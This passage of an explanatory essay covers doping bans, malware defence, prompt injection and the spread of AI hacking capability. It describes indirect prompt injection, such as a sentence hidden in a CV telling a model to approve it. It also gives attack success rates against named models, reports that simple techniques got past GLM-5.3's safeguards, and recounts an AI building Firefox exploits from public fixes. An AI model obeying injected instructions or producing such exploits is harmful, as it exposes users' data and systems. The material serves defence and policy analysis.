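Sports bodies kept the ban and tried to isolate the event. They did not recognise its records. World Aquatics, the governing body for swimming, had adopted a rule in 2025 that lets it exclude anyone who takes part in or supports such an event, even if they take no drugs.

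That may not be enough to keep athletes away. Hunter Armstrong, who raced without drugs and won the 50 metres backstroke, said that eight members of the American national team had asked how to enter the next Enhanced Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*). Many elite athletes earn little from their sport, so they may be drawn more by the prize money than by the drugs.

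*Health and Performance Challenges in the Era of Human Enhancement* notes that the organisers' promotional material relied on the idea that doping is already common, but that most athletes under WADA's rules do not appear to dope. A separate event for enhanced athletes would not protect those athletes from cheating, since a rival could still gain by doping secretly in the drug-free competition.

### What a ban that people often break still achieves

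Even when a ban does not stop athletes from doping, it can limit how much of a drug they take. Athletics began widespread testing outside competitions around 1990. The women's world records in the shot put and discus, set in 1987 and 1988, stood for more than 35 years, even though training improved. A likely reason is that athletes could no longer take steroids as heavily, but East Germany's state doping programme also ended around the same time.

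Officials also need the ban to manage doping, because it gives them the authority to demand blood samples for biological passports, investigate suppliers and take back medals. If the rules allowed doping, an athlete who lost to someone on EPO would have no grounds for complaint. Similarly, a ban on sexual deepfakes can give victims a right to have images removed even if most people who make them escape punishment.

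Athletes' belief that others obey the ban matters too. *Racing Clean in a Tainted World*, a study of British distance runners who do not dope, describes a vicious circle in which both doping and the belief that others dope increase the risk of more doping. Visible enforcement can weaken that belief, but officials who only pretend to enforce the ban may strengthen it.

Enforcement burdens clean athletes too. Those in the highest American risk group have to name an hour each day when testers can find them, and can face a ban if they miss too many tests. WADA has a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, and Carveth reports that the United States has withheld $11.4 million in dues in a dispute over positive tests by Chinese swimmers. WADA has already cut some research funding. Because enforcement depends on better tests, these cuts could weaken the ban more than harsher penalties could strengthen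 it.

Member teams of the Movement for Credible Cycling accept stricter rules than WADA's Code requires. In December 2026, the movement called on the sport to "face reality" about doping, according to Kinsella (2026) in *Doping has not disappeared from the peloton*.

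## Malware and prompt injection: limiting damage when attackers get in

Computer security specialists accepted long ago that they could not keep every attacker out. They still try to stop malicious software, or malware, from reaching a computer, but they also plan for the times when it does. This planning has reduced some losses much more than others. It is now the main advice for prompt injection too, a newer problem in which an AI system treats text it reads as an instruction to follow.

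### Why no program can recognise every virus

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The proof that no program can recognise them all without error comes from Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. It assumes that a perfect detector exists, one that examines any program and always reports correctly whether it is a virus, and shows that this leads to a contradiction:

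1. If someone has a perfect detector, a programmer can put a copy of it inside a new program. Call the new program Contrary.
2. When Contrary starts, it runs the detector on Contrary itself.
3. If the detector's answer is "virus", Contrary does nothing. It infects no other program, so it is not a virus and the answer was wrong.
4. If the answer is "not a virus", Contrary infects another program. It is therefore a virus, and the answer was wrong again.
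5. The detector gives a wrong answer about Contrary in both cases, so it was not perfect.

A detector that watches what a program does, instead of examining its code, has the same problem. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, even though it is doing its normal job. To tell this kind of copying from the harmful kind, the detector would again have to recognise viruses perfectly.

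Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the proof shows only that every detector must fail on some program. A detector could still be right about nearly all the programs people run. It could even avoid one type of error completely, though not usefully, since a detector that calls every program a virus will never miss one. Antivirus companies choose a balance between missing viruses and annoying customers with false alarms.

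The proof also covers only programs that classify other programs, not programs that restrict them. For example, a computer can give a suspicious program a temporary copy of the files and delete the copy afterwards, so that nothing the program infects survives. This also discards any useful work, so a practical system would have to allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a system could not be perfect, but somebody would have to define harmful behaviour precisely enough. *A Bypass of Cohen’s Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) replaces virus detection with a kind of risk assessment that a computer can carry out for a large class of program behaviours.

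Cohen still saw a role for defence, though he expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. A defender can write a detector for any particular virus, and an attacker can then write a virus that evades it. He suggested that defenders might accept false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch a large number. He also described a crude way to remove a virus without identifying it, by deleting every file written after a given date. Restoring a computer from an old backup has the same effect.

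Completely preventing the spread of viruses was possible, but it required computers to exchange nothing, which few people would accept. The claim that viruses were unpreventable therefore depended partly on how much people valued sharing. Cohen (1984) thought the only protection of practical interest was to limit both what users share and how far shared information can travel. If a file can pass from one department to a second but no further, a virus in it can't reach a third.

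### Planning for an intruder

Many organisations used to protect the border between their network and the internet, and trusted nearly everything inside it. One stolen password could give an intruder access to the payroll, the customer records and the backups. The alternative, often called "assume breach", is to arrange the network so that an intruder can't do much damage.

Several older practices limit the damage when attackers get in, including backups, restricting each account's access (least privilege) and dividing the network (segmentation). Czybik and colleagues recommended the last two against phishing. Patching (installing a software maker's fixes) is prevention in the ordinary sense, because it removes the weakness an attacker would have used.

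In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on a stricter version, known as zero trust. Under zero trust, a computer is not trusted just because it is inside the company's building. Each time someone asks for a file or a service, the system checks who they are, what device they are using and whether they need access. It grants access only for that session. NIST advises organisations to assume that an attacker is already present. It also acknowledges that some risk will remain, because an attacker might steal a valid user's password or take over the system that makes the access decisions.

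Two attacks in 2017 showed what these measures can do and what happens without them. In May, the WannaCry malware spread around the world through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and the National Audit Office found that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps. In June, the NotPetya malware spread partly with stolen passwords, so it could also reach computers that had the fix. It wiped machines across the shipping company Maersk, which kept its list of who could log in to what on about 150 servers. The servers backed up one another, but they were all connected, and NotPetya destroyed nearly all of them. Wired reported that Maersk recovered the list from a single server in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected. Maersk put its losses at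 up to $300 million.

The company's copies protected it against the failure of one server but not against an attack on all its servers at once. For this reason, security advice now includes keeping at least one backup that nobody can reach or change from the main network.

### What ransomware figures show

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. It is a good test of assume-breach security because the organisation should be able to restore its files from backups without the key.

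Some evidence on ransomware is encouraging. In 2025, the security company Sophos surveyed 3,400 organisations that ransomware had hit in the past year. Attackers had encrypted data in 50 percent of cases, down from 70 percent a year earlier, and the average cost of recovery, not counting any ransom, had fallen from $2.73 million to $1.53 million. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers, reported that the share of its clients who paid fell from about 85 percent at the start of 2019 to 25 percent at the end of 2024. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, estimated that total ransom payments fell from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024.

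Better preparation probably explains part of this, but nobody can say how much. Police also disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups, early in 2024, and another group shut down after cheating its own partners. Estimates of how often victims pay also differ. In the Sophos survey, nearly half of the organisations whose data attackers had encrypted paid, about twice the share Coveware reported. Both companies sell services to victims, and neither has a random sample of all attacks.

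Attackers respond to backups by targeting them. In a 2024 Sophos survey, attackers had tried to reach the backups in 94 percent of cases and succeeded in 57 percent of those attempts. Victims who lost their backups typically spent $3 million on recovery, eight times as much as those whose backups survived. The difference overstates the value of the backups themselves, since an organisation that protects its backups has probably protected other things too. But a backup is worth much less if an intruder can delete it.

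Criminals now often copy data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, which lets them extort even victims with good backups. Restoring files from a backup doesn't make a copied medical record secret again. Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, was attacked this way in February 2024. The attackers used a stolen password to enter through a remote-access service that did not require a second login check. The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom, and a second group then demanded more money for the same data. The stolen records covered about 190 million people.

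Limiting access and keeping less data can both reduce the damage from this kind of theft, because intruders can copy only what they can reach. Prevention is still worthwhile when an organization plans for intruders. The second login check that Change Healthcare lacked, for example, costs very little. Patching matters more as AI systems that find software flaws leave defenders less time to install fixes.

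### Why databases could be fixed

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on websites, and the comparison is central to the argument that prompt injection may never go away. Many websites store information in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a page asks for a customer's name and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a name can change what the database does. This attack has exposed entire customer databases.

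Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling the slot, so it treats the text as data even if it looks like a command.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models lack the separation that made this possible. He gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. The model receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one long text, so an applicant can hide a sentence in the CV that the model takes as an instruction to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker doesn't need direct access to the AI system and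 only has to write something that it will later read.

A language model turns all this text into a single series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. This process does not separate commands from other content. Developers can train a model to prioritize their instructions, label the untrusted text, or use a second program to look for suspicious passages. David C says these methods can make attacks harder, but that they all try to add a distinction between commands and content to a technology that lacks one.

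The article therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them, like a caretaker who opens an office for a stranger with a convincing story. Programmers can usually fix this by making the program check whose request it is carrying out. David C doubts that this will work for a language model, which may not be able to tell.

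The history of SQL injection is a reason for urgency as well as hope. Specialists described the attack in the 1990s, but by the time attacks peaked in about 2010, many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. Safer methods, such as the parameterised query, became normal only after a decade of stolen data, and the attack is now rare. David C fears that companies will repeat this with AI by building language models into most of their software before they learn how to contain the damage. There may be no equivalent of the parameterised query for language models.

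### Giving a deceived system less to misuse

David C's main advice is to assume that an attacker can deceive the model and to limit the damage the attacker can then do. Developers should ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. They should then restrict those tools with ordinary software that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If the system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system "may not be a good use case" for a language model.

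The article recommends a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads something from another party, its permissions should drop to that party's level. A stranger who emails a company can't look through its customer records, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

Most of these measures have a counterpart in the defence against malware:

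| Measure | Against malware | Against prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An account reaches only the files its owner needs | A model reading a stranger's email loses access to private records |
| Segmentation | An intruder in one part of a network cannot enter the next | The model that reads untrusted text has no tools |
| Patching | The software maker corrects a known weakness | The developer retrains the model on newly found attacks |
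| Monitoring | Staff look for unusual logins | Staff look for failed or unusual uses of tools |
| Recovery | The organisation restores files from a backup | The system holds a payment or message so that someone can cancel it |

The comparison is weakest for patching. A software patch usually fixes a particular vulnerability permanently, whereas training only makes a model less likely to follow a certain kind of instruction. David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

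OpenAI reached similar conclusions from its own products. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published two weeks after the NCSC article, says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it with scams against people. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can click, type and use a person's logged-in accounts. OpenAI trained another AI system to attack the agent in simulations, where the attacker could see the agent's reasoning and learn from each failed attack. OpenAI then retrained the agent on the attacks that had worked. It plans to keep finding new kinds of attack before criminals do, to make attacks harder to carry out.

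OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) puts more weight on containment. It compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can grant refunds and will sometimes hear false stories from customers. Companies train such employees to recognise fraud, but they also limit how much the employees can refund. OpenAI applies the same idea to private information. If its software detects that ChatGPT is about to send something it learned in a conversation to an outside address, the software either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for permission.

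Suppose people try to deceive a company's AI refund agent 1,000 times a year, succeed 3 percent of the time and get $2,000 from each success. The company loses $60,000 a year. If ordinary software limits automatic refunds to $50, the same 30 successes cost $1,500. Making the agent harder to deceive would reduce the loss as much only if it cut the success rate to less than 0.1 percent. However, the limit makes honest customers with larger claims wait for a person.

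### How often attacks now succeed

AI companies publish safety documents called system cards with new models and use them to report how well the models resist prompt injection. The 2026 results vary greatly with the model, the setting and the number of attack attempts.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th |
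| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03%; 2.09% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

Figures from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, show how much persistence helps an attacker. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, but the success rate rose to 79 percent after 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1 percent. If the attempts had been independent, attackers without those safeguards to overcome would have reached 79 percent after eight attempts. They needed 200, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. A developer who can identify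 the harder situations has a reason to limit the model to them.

VentureBeat also reported coding results for Opus 4.8, which look worse than the older model's, probably because the tests differed. The later test used an attacking program that adapted to the model's replies. A low rate of successful attacks may therefore reflect a weak test rather than a strong model. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests, so those tests can no longer measure further progress.

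Opus 5 is the best evidence that the problem is shrinking. No attacks succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder contrasted with OpenAI's statement that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent could plausibly produce no successes in 129 tries. Real attackers also look for cases the testers missed. In September, Anthropic described its newer Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect prompt injection.

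For OpenAI's models, the difference between direct and indirect attacks matters most. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 percent of attacks made directly through its instructions, but 97.13 percent of those hidden in outside content. The figures date from 7 October, when OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Two months earlier, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that 3.77 percent of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. If the two tests are comparable, indirect attacks are about a quarter less likely to succeed against the newer model.

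A company's chance of suffering a theft depends on how many people attack the model it uses and on what the model can do once an attack succeeds, so none of these percentages measures that chance. In a public competition that Gray Swan designed with British and American government institutes, attackers made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded against every model at least once. Published defences have also repeatedly failed once testers adapted to them.

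### Designs that work even when the model fails

A developer can also build a system in which an attacker who manipulates the model gains little. In 2025 Debenedetti and co-authors at Google and ETH Zurich described such a design, called CaMeL. CaMeL uses two language models and an ordinary program that controls them. David C lists the paper among the first major publications on this approach.

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send a sales report to the address in Anna's latest email. The first model receives only the manager's request and writes a plan in code to find the email, extract the address and send the report there. The second model reads the email and returns the address, but it has no tools and can't change the plan. The controlling program runs the plan and records where each piece of information came from. Before it sends anything, it checks the action against rules such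 as "sales reports may go only to employees".

An instruction hidden in Anna's email can't add a step, because the model that reads the email doesn't choose the steps. It can still make the second model return the wrong address. The rule about employees covers that case, and it works because the program records that the address came from an email and not from the manager. As in the approach Evans describes for viruses, the system can limit what an attack does without recognising it.

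The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. On a standard set of office tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent with its security guarantees in force, while an unprotected system completed 84 percent. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff for a bank, but the score doesn't account for the work of writing the rules, which must be strict enough to stop attacks without making the assistant constantly ask for permission.

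Some jobs do not fit the design. If the manager says "do whatever Anna's email asks", nobody can write the plan before reading the email, so the untrusted text has to influence the steps. The guarantee also covers only actions. A hidden sentence could still lead the second model to give a misleading summary, and the manager might then make a bad decision even though the system broke no rule.

A later paper by Beurer-Kellner and co-authors, some of whom worked on CaMeL, sets out several designs for different situations. In the strictest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as tracking an order or calling a member of staff, and never reads the results. That leaves very little for an attacker to exploit, but the assistant can do little more than a telephone menu. Designs that allow the model more freedom give weaker protection. The choice therefore depends on the job, and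 an assistant that can read everything and do anything is the hardest to protect.

### Is the problem permanent?

David C's article says at one point that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" and at another that the risk can't be mitigated. The first claim has better support. Cohen's proof applies to every possible virus detector, but neither David C nor OpenAI offers a comparable proof about language models. They argue from how current models work and from past defences, which reduced the problem without ending it.

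That is still a serious argument, because the lack of separation between instructions and content explains why one defence after another has fallen short. But the explanation describes current architectures, and it would no longer hold if engineers built a capable model that received instructions and content through separate channels and never treated one as the other.

Such a model might still be deceived, as OpenAI's comparison with scams suggests. An accounts clerk who knows that an invoice is not an order from the boss may still pay a false one. A database only stores a false invoice, but people want AI agents to act on what they read. A new architecture might therefore stop models from confusing instructions with data, but the risk from false information would last as long as agents use information from strangers. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation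 better than a person. That would be a great improvement, but it wouldn't rule out deception, since people fall for scams every day.

The evidence therefore suggests that nobody can now eliminate successful prompt injection, though developers can reduce it substantially. Anthropic cut the success rate on one outside test by more than half between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It makes sense to accept that some attacks on current systems will succeed, and to set a condition for revisiting that decision. For example, a company could agree to reconsider its limits on an assistant if independent attackers failed over many thousands of adaptive attempts in the same setting where it uses the model. It should keep the limits until then, because an attack on a powerful assistant may do irreversible damage.

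### Who has to be careful

A developer who says prompt injection can't be fully prevented may also be telling users to protect themselves. OpenAI's December article, for example, ends by advising users to let the agent work without being logged in where possible, check carefully when it asks for confirmation, and give it narrow tasks instead of telling it to take whatever action is needed.

This advice is sensible, and OpenAI also retrains its models and blocks suspicious transfers. But users are badly placed to catch the attacks that get through. They can't see a hidden sentence on a web page, and someone who approves dozens of requests a day will soon stop reading them. Some attacks need no action from the user at all. Cross cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract data this way. Limiting agents to narrow tasks also removes much of the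 convenience that companies advertise when they sell a general agent.

Programmers fixed SQL injection by changing how websites sent queries to databases, and the makers of programming tools made the safe method standard. The fix did not depend on visitors being careful about what they typed. David C likewise addresses the article to the people who design, build and run AI systems. A developer could follow the toolmakers' example by giving an agent no access to a person's accounts by default and granting it for one task at a time.

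Developers have less reason to do this if the losses fall on their customers, as with the AI company in the fraud example. Britain's rules on payment fraud suggest a possible remedy. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim, even though the customer approved the payment. This gives banks a reason to delay or question suspicious transfers. If a similar rule made developers cover losses caused by deceived AI agents, even when the customer had confirmed the action, developers would have more reason to limit what those agents can do.

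## AI capabilities that spread: using the delay to prepare

A company can limit what its own AI agents do, but not the models that attackers run on their own computers. Governments and developers have to decide how hard to try to keep a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, away from attackers. Nonproliferation is a policy of preventing most people from getting such a capability. The alternative is to assume that it will spread and use the time before it does to prepare.

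### Why a fixed capability gets harder to restrict

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* bases the case for preparing on two opposite trends in cost. The best model costs more to train each year because developers keep using more computing power. But once one developer's model reaches a given level of capability, matching it soon becomes much cheaper.

A policy can therefore target the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, or a fixed capability, meaning one particular level of ability. Few companies can afford to build frontier systems, so a government can hope to monitor all of those companies. To stop terrorists from using AI, however, the government has to restrict a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid.

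Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with that ability costs $100 million to train when the first company builds one, and that the cost then falls by 90 percent a year. At first the government only has to watch a handful of large companies. After two years anyone with $1 million can train such a model, and after four years anyone with $10,000 can. The government has to watch far more people each year, so it becomes more likely to miss someone who is training one.

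Running costs have already fallen quickly. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released about five months later, cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which include profit margins and are a poor guide to the cost of training a model. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

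Nuclear weapons would have been much harder to contain if they had followed the same path. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Permanent restrictions on an AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective. Toner applies this argument only to people misusing AI, not to AI systems taking control themselves.

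### Is the delay long enough?

Toner's strategy still includes temporary restrictions, because they lengthen the adaptation buffer. The strategy works only if the buffer is longer than the time defenders need to prepare.

Suppose experts see that AI will soon be able to break into hospital computers, and criminals get that ability six months later. If hospitals need 15 months to prepare, criminals can exploit them for nine months. At $20 million a month, the damage comes to $180 million. Delaying the criminals by three months would save $60 million, which is worthwhile if it costs honest users less than $20 million per month of delay. Helping the hospitals finish three months earlier would save just as much. Once hospitals have the full 15 months to prepare, delaying criminals further saves nothing.

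All of this assumes that the hospitals start work at once. If they wait until the first attacks, they will be exposed for 15 months no matter how long the delay was.

Besides delay, Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by spotting dangerous capabilities earlier. Some AI companies already run uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Governments could then warn the operators of power and water systems and help them change their security. Software makers could build the latest models' abilities into defensive tools before attackers get similar models. Toner also wants plans for how the whole economy would recover from a major attack, which would extend the assume-breach approach beyond single organisations.

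Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes publicly available models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

### The case for nonproliferation

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for much stronger restrictions in 2025. As Toner reconstructs the argument, advanced AI could make it far easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon. Enough people want to do this that some will try, nobody can reliably stop them now, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. On this view, society has to prevent such people from getting the models indefinitely. The three proposed tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and adding safeguards that make models less likely to help with attacks.

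Toner accepts every step of the argument except its conclusion. The case for restriction is strongest where defenders could never be ready, because no buffer would be long enough and every year without an attack is a gain. But if the capability keeps getting cheaper, restriction only postpones the attack unless something else changes. Supporters of permanent nonproliferation therefore need to explain how it could survive falling costs, while those who favour adaptation need to show how the defences will be ready.

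The two sides are sometimes closer than they sound. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders a head start. Some of them are at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorists, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. This leads their opponents to attack a plan for permanent control that few nonproliferation advocates support.

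### Controls that keep growing

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to judge how drastic a restriction is. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action.

Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because officials expect a harm that nobody has yet shown to occur. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration. An intervention can be extraordinary without all three, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

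A company that withholds its own model acts on expected harm and turns away honest customers, but it uses no government power. An emergency order against all open-weight models would also act on expected harm and shut out honest users, and it would use government power to do so.

Kapoor and Narayanan worry most that controls would escalate. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to capable closed ones. It might go on to require a license for each release or limit where researchers can work. They ask anyone who supports extraordinary measures to specify in advance where to stop.

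This slippery-slope argument is stronger than many because it explains why one step would lead to the next. As costs fall, a fixed set of controls covers less of the problem each year. But escalation isn't inevitable. Kapoor and Narayanan use the American government's past treatment of encryption software as a warning. The government restricted exports of the software, proposed built-in access for itself, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, however, and encryption now protects online banking.

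They would rather invest in resilience, and history offers some support for this. When malicious programs began to spread across the internet, governments didn't restrict computers. Software makers improved their testing, paid outsiders to report flaws and distributed fixes faster. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search for software flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited too, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites.

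This plan's weak point is the government that has to carry it out. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American federal government is not known for handling these well. They suspect that restrictions appeal to officials partly because the executive can impose them alone. If these requirements slow the preparations, defenders will need more than the few months they are likely to get. That would strengthen the case for limited delay, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept may help in the short run.

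### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

These arguments were tested on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company considered it the first model that could write sophisticated exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into systems) entirely by itself. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected defenders use the model to look for flaws first.

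Within 143 days of the Mythos announcement, anyone could download a model with some of the same abilities. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the weights were on the hosting site Hugging Face from 28 August.

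Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that critics expected such protections to be harder to enforce after the release. Z.ai argued against restricted access on grounds of fairness, saying it wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced tools too, not only a few companies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Hugging Face, which used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach.

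*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers the same result. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against Anthropic's protected models.

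Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in these conclusions. But other testers also rated GLM-5.3 highly. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write exploits, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2 two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had meanwhile scored another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, at 32 percent on the same test.

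GLM-5.3 did less well at complete attacks. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it finished three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it trailed the leading closed models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 is also far too large for an ordinary laptop. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware barrier brutal, although an attacker can avoid it by renting access to the model online.

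### Measuring the lag

Researchers measure how far an open model is behind closed ones by finding a closed model that performs about equally well and comparing release dates. AISI did this for GLM-5.2 in July. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On one of the simulated company networks AISI built, which AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

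AISI trusts the second comparison less because it covers only a few networks and because a model with enough hacking skill may still stall there if it can't keep to a long plan. The simulations also had no defenders fighting back. In separate tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from February.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the lag for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many hacking tests. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months.

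| Who measured | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | The best available since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

Epoch AI's figure for GLM-5.3 puts it level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. So the open model had come close to Mythos at writing exploits but had not caught up across the whole range of hacking tests. Defenders had less than five months to prepare for the spread of exploit writing at close to Mythos's level, and have had longer to prepare for the other hacking skills.

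The average lag would have been a poor guide to how much time there was to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so a typical leading model would have reached its level around November 2026. An open-weight model four to seven months behind that trend would have matched it between March and June 2027. GLM-5.3's exploit scores in August would have surprised anyone who planned on those dates. AISI had warned in July that its figures couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat Mythos's jump.

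### How long defenders take

Defenders used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software through Project Glasswing, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the software maker has written a fix and they have installed it. Chmura predicted in April that attacks on known but unfixed flaws would increase over the following months.

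Epoch AI tested one form of this danger on Firefox, a web browser with about 200 million users. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes changes to the browser's code before users receive them in an update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Epoch AI gave the AI model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to build an attack (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*).

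The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each, it produced a web page that could take a file from a visitor's computer without further action by the visitor. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model's providers never refused a request, but the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

The $1,000 price excludes the cost of preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including building a realistic test environment, so a newcomer could not simply have bought a working attack for $1,000. It spent about the same on Google Chrome and failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which might be such a model, was due in early November.

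The attacks on the latest versions of Firefox also relied on a previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The researchers harmed no users, and the fix made this route harder for others to use.

Both browsers now receive weekly updates, but that may not be fast enough. If a fix becomes public just after an update, users could wait seven days for the next one, and an attacker who needs two days to build an attack from the fix would have five days to use it. Software makers can shorten that time by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship. Otherwise, a project like Glasswing can also help attackers, because each flaw that defenders find leads to a fix that attackers can read.

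A browser company can change its release schedule within weeks, but improving security at thousands of hospitals and schools is much harder. Kapoor and Narayanan list hospitals and schools among the places at real risk, along with power grids and small government agencies. Nobody has measured how long all of them need to prepare. Thousands of flaws were found in less than five months, but that is very unlikely to have been enough time for every hospital to prepare.

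### What happened in October

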